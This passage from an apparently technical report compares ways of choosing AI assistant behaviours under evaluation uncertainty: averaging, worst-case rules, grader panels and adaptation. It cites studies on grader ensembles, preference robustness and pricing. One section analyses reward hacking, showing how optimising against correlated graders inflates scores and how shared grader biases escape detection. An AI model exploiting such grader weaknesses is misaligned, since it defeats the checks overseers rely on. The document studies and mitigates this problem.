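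Bayesians reply that the shop relies on probabilities even if it doesn't state them. If it deploys B only because B scores higher under Autumn, it is acting as if Autumn had a probability above 0.39, assuming that it cares about the average score and divides the remaining probability equally among the other cases. Stating the number lets other people challenge it. A manager who thinks Autumn has a 10% chance can see that B gives up a lot of average score to protect against Autumn.

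Savage adds that ignoring probabilities can mean ignoring what people know. He imagines an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Someone using minimax regret to decide whether to take the bet would toss a coin, because the largest possible regret is the same either way, even though most people in 1954 would have had a firm opinion. In the preface to the book's 1972 edition, Savage lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

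Savage is more sympathetic to minimax regret in the earlier text. He accepts that people may be too unsure of their own probabilities to act on them, and that minimax regret can then be a reasonable choice if the largest regret is small compared with what other options risk. In the shop's table, C's maximum regret of 10 isn't very small compared with B's 16.

The two positions differ less in practice than in principle. The shop only needs to know whether the probability of Autumn is above or below the point where the choice changes. If every defensible estimate is below 20%, A beats B and C however the remaining probability is divided among the other three realisations, so the exact number does not matter. If the estimates run from 10% to 60%, both A and B fail Mukundan and colleagues' test. The shop can then collect more evidence, restrict what the assistant handles or choose by a cautious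 rule. A cautious rule does reflect an attitude to risk, as Bayesians say, but Mukundan and colleagues are right that choosing 35% would not improve the evidence.

Some details of an evaluation do not have probabilities. The choice between the usual grader and the strict one depends on what the shop wants, so a 25% weight on the strict grader expresses how much the shop cares about strictness. Averaging such weights with forecasts produces a number that is hard to interpret. Settling the standard first and using probabilities only for what may happen is clearer.

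The shop may also be able to change its choice later, which reduces the need for caution at the start. Savage notes that the largest regret is often small because observation is inexpensive. Suppose the shop deploys A for a year, keeps B ready and grades a sample of recent answers every month. If the conditions simulated in Autumn arrive on the first day and the shop switches to B after a month, its average regret over the year is 17/12, or about 1.4 points, much less than C's maximum of 10. If the shop takes six months to notice and switch, the average is 8.5. Switching later works for wrong answers about parcels but not for irreversible harm, where the worst score before deployment matters much more.

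## Tests of whether robust selection improves results

A company can test a selection rule by using some evaluation realisations to choose a behaviour and others to score it. The held-back realisations must not influence the choice. Otherwise the optimiser's curse inflates the chosen behaviour's score, and a worst-case rule is credited for good results on the same case it was designed to protect against.

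The table of prompts A to D from the last section gives a small example. The shop holds back one realisation at a time, chooses a prompt using the other three, and looks up that prompt's score on the one it held back.

| Held back | Choice by average | Score | Choice by worst score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | A (tied with B) | 96 | B | 80 |
| Strict | A | 84 | B | 78 |
| Reworded | A | 90 | B | 79 |
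| Autumn | A | 58 | A | 58 |

The cautious rule never does better. When Autumn is among the three realisations used for choosing, the shop gives up 6 to 16 points for protection it does not need in the held-back realisation. When Autumn is held back, the other three all favour A, so the rule offers no protection. Caution would help if the shop held back a second autumn-like realisation, such as autumn messages from another region. The test result therefore depends on how closely the held-back conditions resemble those in the plausible set.

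The comparison should also be fair on cost. Four graders usually have less random error than one, however the shop combines their scores, so a worst-case rule over four graders should compete with the plain average of the same four. If L is the score in later use, the total gain splits into three parts:

L(adapted) − L(single) = [L(average) − L(single)] + [L(robust) − L(average)] + [L(adapted) − L(robust)]

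"Single" is the fixed behaviour chosen using one realisation, "average" is the one chosen using the average of several, and "robust" is the one chosen by applying a robust rule to the same several. "Adapted" means that the company may choose again later or for each case. The first bracket comes from using more evidence, which helps largely by averaging out noise. The second is what caution adds, and it is the only one that is evidence for robust selection. The third is what adaptation adds.

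### Known groups and unseen domains

Machine-learning researchers ran into this distinction when they tried to train more robust models. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into known groups and minimised the loss on the worst one:

min_θ max_g E[ℓ(θ) | group g]

In one of their datasets, waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so an ordinary network tends to misclassify those in front of land. The worst-group objective did little by itself, because a large network can fit every training example, leaving almost no loss on any group. Combined with strong regularisation (limits on how closely the network fits its training data), the objective raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks.

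*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a harder test called DomainBed, which trains a model on several kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, and tests it on a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. Every method had the same network and the same tuning effort. None of the specialised methods, including the worst-group one, beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than about one percentage point. *Wild-Time* later found much the same when the test data came from after the training period.

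The two results are compatible. Sagawa and colleagues tested on new examples from the groups they had trained on, whereas DomainBed tests on a new domain. The comparison is not exact, because Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst group and DomainBed measures average accuracy. But it suggests that a worst-case method helps most when the developer can name the groups in advance.

### Panels of graders under heavy selection

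The optimiser's curse also affects a grader that picks the best of many candidates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how far a panel of graders helps. By the same formula as for correlated errors across realisations, if J graders have equally large errors with an average correlation of ϱ, their plain average is as accurate as that of

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ϱ)

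independent graders. Four graders with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of additional graders with the same correlation would be worth more than 2.

Disagreement within the panel reveals only the errors that averaging reduces. If three graders give a reply 8, 8 and 9, its true quality could be about 8, or it could be 5 if all three overrate friendly replies by about 3 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so the shop needs outside evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the customer got the right refund.

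Under standard assumptions about the errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that the panel overestimates the best of K candidates by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant bias, where v measures the spread of the panel's average error. Going from 2 candidates to 32 more than doubles this limit. Compared with one grader, four independent graders would halve it, but four graders equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones would lower it by 18%.

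The researchers found that four reward models (models trained to score responses) from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low because they measured each model's error against another learned grader, and any mistake by that grader looks like an error shared by all four.

They then compared ways of combining five graders' scores on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each rule picked one. On 120 held-back problems, the plain average picked a correct answer 12 times, and the worst-case rule, which uses the lowest of the five scores, did so 13 times. The best single grader was correct 9 times. A perfect rule would have been correct 44 times, because the other problems had no correct answer among the 32.

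The worst-case rule therefore had no detectable advantage over averaging with the same amount of compute, though with so few problems an advantage of up to about four percentage points remains possible. Averaging across the panel of five picked correct answers 2.8 points more often than using its members individually (95% range 0.3 to 5.8), and it overstated the quality of the chosen answers less.

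### Confidence weights and disputed cases

A panel of graders can also do more than average its scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used pairs of graders to train a small language model on medical and scientific questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question, the graders rated each from 1 to 5 against a rubric, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the average for that question.

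Their method changes plain averaging in two ways. It weights each grader by 1/(1 + Var), where Var is the variance of the probabilities that the grader assigns to the five possible ratings. If one grader is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between 2 and 4, the second has a variance of 1 and gets half the weight, so the combined rating is 3.67 instead of 3.5. The method also drops disputed answers from training. For the medical questions, an answer is disputed if its ratings differ by more than 1.2 points.

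The table shows percentage results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. GPT-4o-mini did the original grading but was also one of the training graders, so Liu and colleagues had an outside model, GLM-5.3-Flash, regrade some of the answers.

| Graders used in training | GPT-4o-mini's grading | GLM's grading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek alone | 33.8 | 33.2 |
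| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | – |
| The same, disputed answers dropped | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted | 33.0 | – |
| The same, disputed answers dropped | 36.4 | 35.5 |

The full method beat the best single grader by 2.5 points, and by 2.3 points when the outside grader scored the results. The other pair's gain was smaller and disappeared on regrading, where the pair scored below DeepSeek alone.

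The best-performing pair of graders has no HealthBench result for plain averaging with disputed answers kept, which would be the fairest comparison. Plain averaging with disputed answers dropped scored 29.5, worse than either grader alone.

The results also depend heavily on the threshold for a dispute. For the best pair, the score on half of the questions was 33.1 when nothing was dropped, 23.5 with a threshold of 25% of the rating range, 36.5 with 30% and 33.7 with 35%. These jumps suggest that luck in training plays a large part. Liu and colleagues checked the 30% threshold on the other half of the questions and got 36.2, but both halves tested the same trained model, so the check cannot rule out a lucky training run. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, where they repeated the training five times, the gain over the best single grader was 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

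Dropping disputes can also discard useful warnings. In later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the dropped cases, so the disputes mostly reflected a difference in strictness. GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 to an answer that contradicted an essential rubric item, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. A worst-case rule would have used the lower rating, but dropping the answer meant the model learned nothing from the mistake.

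### Training against uncertain preferences

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, built caution into the training objective itself. Their baseline, NashMD, trains a model to write responses that hold up against any competitor's, given a fixed estimate p*_ij of how often people prefer response i to response j. The robust version allows every set of preferences p that satisfies

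Σ_{i<j} [p_ij ln(p_ij / p*_ij) + (1 − p_ij) ln((1 − p_ij) / (1 − p*_ij))] ≤ ρ

This makes narrow preferences much easier to reverse than strong ones. Turning a 52% preference into 48% uses about 0.003 of the budget ρ, while weakening an 80% preference to 50% uses 0.22. With a budget of 0.05, only the first change is possible.

The model then maximises its win rate against the worst combination of competitor and preferences, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. For language models, each round of training works roughly as follows:

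1. The main model and a trained competitor each write a response.
2. A small network shifts the estimated preferences against the main model.
3. A multiplier raises the cost of shifting them if the average shift exceeds ρ, and lowers it otherwise.
4. The main model and the competitor are each updated to win more often.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that a version for short, fixed lists of responses converges, but their proof does not cover the language-model version, which is an approximation.

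Three language models that were not used in training compared the robust model's summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts with the baseline's. The table gives the robust model's win rate, with a margin of error of about 3 points. "Pairwise" and "score-based" describe how the preference model used in training compares two summaries.

| Trained model and preference model | ρ | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
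|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, pairwise | 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| Qwen-1.5B, pairwise | 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-1.5B, score-based | 0.01 | 49.6% | 50.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-1.5B, score-based | 0.05 | 57.4% | 59.3% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-2B, score-based | 0.01 | 54.2% | 51.8% | 46.2% |
| Gemma-2B, score-based | 0.05 | 64.0% | 72.0% | 58.3% |

The robust method clearly wins all nine comparisons with the larger budget. With the smaller budget, it wins four and loses one, and the other four are too close to call. This is good evidence that the trained models do better under preferences they did not train on, but weaker evidence that the uncertainty set is the reason, because the robust method also changes the competitor used in training. The baseline's competitor is a mixture of the current and original models, while the robust method's competitor trains alongside the main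 model. Running the robust method with a budget of zero would separate the effects of the two changes. The three judges may also all prefer detail, which could favor the robust method because its summaries are longer than the baseline's in several published examples.

Training a model for a large shift in preferences can hurt its performance when the actual shift is small. This is clearest in small artificial games with three possible responses. When preferences shifted by as much as the model had trained for, its worst-case value was 0.016 to 0.049 higher than the baseline's, on a scale close to a win probability. But a model trained for a shift of 0.4 did worse than the baseline on average when preferences shifted by only 0.05 or 0.10. For the summaries, Ahmed and colleagues describe performance on the original preferences as strong, but the win rates they report come from the outside judges,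 so the size of any loss is unclear.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a comparison with averaging. The task was to continue film reviews, and the estimated preferences were the average preferences of three simulated groups of readers. In the main setting, the robust model beat the baseline under 77% to 99% of simulated shifts in preferences. Training for larger shifts lowered this share. The simulated shifts resembled those the model had trained against, and the share does not measure the size of the wins.

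### A portfolio of control programs

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short programs to control hot steel rolling, in which a mill thins a slab over as many as 25 passes. They chose programs by their average score on 81 simulated cases and tested them unchanged on 42 others, which included thicker slabs, thinner targets and several changes at once.

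The researchers had two pools of programs, one with 18 from a single search and one with 156 from a series of 15 restarted searches. From each pool, they took the best single program and a portfolio of four that covered each other's weak cases.

| Pool | Best program, original cases | Best program, shifted cases | Portfolio, shifted cases | Best in pool for each shifted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
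| 18 programs | 60.9 | 41.8 | 58.7 | 63.6 |
| 156 programs | 54.5 | 51.2 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

In the larger pool, the programs' ranking on the original cases closely matched their ranking on the shifted cases (correlation 0.94), so choosing by average score on the original cases worked well. In the smaller pool, the correlation was 0.67, and the best program failed to finish 5 of the 42 shifted cases.

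The failure came from a difference of 0.000015 mm. The program had reached a thickness of 5.400015 mm, which was 3.400015 mm above its 2 mm target, but the mill allowed a reduction of at most 3.4 mm per pass. Since it could not finish in one pass, the program requested a reduction of 0.5 mm, which the simulator treats as no reduction, and repeated the request until the passes ran out. An automated audit had proved that the program would never make the steel too thin, but the audit had no rule requiring the program to make progress.

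The smaller pool's portfolio scored 16.9 points higher than this program on the shifted cases. About four fifths of that gain came from the two families of cases where the program had stalled, so the portfolio mainly protected against one serious fault.

For each new job, however, the simulator runs all four programs in the portfolio and keeps the best result, so the portfolio isn't a single fixed behaviour. Its advantage therefore falls largely in the third bracket, adaptation, and is little evidence of whether a cautious rule would have picked a better single program. The same simulator picks the program and produces the final score, so it never picks the wrong one. A shop that generated four replies to each customer and sent the one its grader scored highest would not have that guarantee.

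### A test on later prices

Unlike the last four studies, *Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (2026) uses data from a later period. It studies pricing on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao and looks for the part of customers' response to prices that stays the same as demand rises and falls.

For example, a product might sell 200 units at a price of 10 and 180 at a price of 11 in a busy month, and 100 and 90 in a quiet one. If sellers mostly charge 11 in busy months and 10 in quiet ones, a model fitted to the pooled data associates the higher price with about 180 sales and the lower with about 100, so it predicts that raising the price increases sales. Within each month, though, sales are 10% lower at the higher price. The method therefore measures the effect of each price relative to a reference price in the same period, as either a difference or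 a ratio. If these relative effects stay exactly the same, the recommended price remains the best. If they change slightly, the loss from following the old recommendation is at most twice the largest change, measured on the chosen scale.

The researchers first tested the method on three months of Taobao records, always training on earlier data and testing on later data. They estimated the value of each method's recommended prices on a scale where the sellers' actual prices score 100. The pooled model scored 89.4, a version that always used ratios scored 122.4, and the full method, which chooses between ratios and differences for each period, scored 128.3. These estimates depend on how well the researchers corrected for the sellers' reasons for setting prices.

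They then ran a randomised trial on about 280,000 items for 26 days in March and April 2026. The total value of sales was 1.16% higher than in the control group (p = 0.037), and the number of purchases was 1.70% higher (p = 0.004). This is the strongest design of the five recent studies, because real customers responded to the new prices in a later period. But the company retrained the model every week and chose again between differences and ratios each time, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of finding a stable pattern from the benefit of updating it. The offline results suggest that both matter, since the ratio scale did better in four of six test periods and the difference scale in the other two.

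### Coverage, averaging or adaptation

The cleanest evidence is for averaging. It comes from the mathematics problems, where every rule used the same graders and a program checked the answers. The gain was modest, and errors the graders share limit how large it can get. Adaptation accounts for much of the portfolio's advantage and an unknown part of the gain on Taobao.

The case for robust selection is strongest where researchers knew what kind of change to expect, as with the bird photographs and the shifted preferences, and weak for unfamiliar changes, as DomainBed found. For drift, *Wild-Time* comes closest to a direct test. It compared models from ordinary and worst-group training on later data, without updating them. None of the five recent studies ran the equivalent test for evaluations, which would mean choosing one behaviour by its average score and another by a robust rule, then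 comparing the two, unchanged, in a later period.

The shop could run this experiment. In spring it would choose prompt A by average score and prompt B by worst score, then randomly assign customers to three groups until the end of autumn. The first group would get A, the second would get B, and the third would get whichever prompt had done best in the previous month. Comparing the first two groups would show how much choosing by worst score helps, and comparing the third group with the second would show how much it helps to update the choice each month. If about three quarters of conversations go well, the shop would need roughly 3,300 graded conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points.
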